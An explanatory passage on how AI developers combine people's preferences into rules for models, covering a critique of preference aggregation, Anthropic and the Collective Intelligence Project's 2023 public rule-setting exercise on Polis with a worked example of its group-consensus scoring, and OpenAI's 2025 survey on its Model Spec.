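Some critics doubt that developers should combine preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that combined preferences may not track people's welfare or what they would find acceptable. They also say current methods confuse what someone prefers overall with their judgement about whether a response meets a particular standard. For example, a rater might enjoy a flattering answer and still agree that a good assistant shouldn't flatter.

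"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, suited to its role. A tutor and a medical assistant could then follow different rules. Each model would have to settle fewer disagreements, but someone would still have to decide who has a stake and what to do if negotiations fail.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They chose participants to reflect the population by age, gender, income and geography. The participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements on Polis, an online discussion platform.

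Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. The organisers favoured statements with support in every group, using a measure that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement and so gives each group equal weight regardless of size. For example, one group might contain 70 per cent of participants and another 30 per cent. A statement with 90 per cent support in the larger group and 50 per cent in the smaller has 78 per cent support overall, but scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ranks higher.

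About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each set of rules and reported that the two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules for them. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the document, and it changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

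Participants in both exercises were chosen more deliberately than in ordinary labelling. But they did not have authority in Coyne's sense, because the companies still decided which suggestions to adopt.
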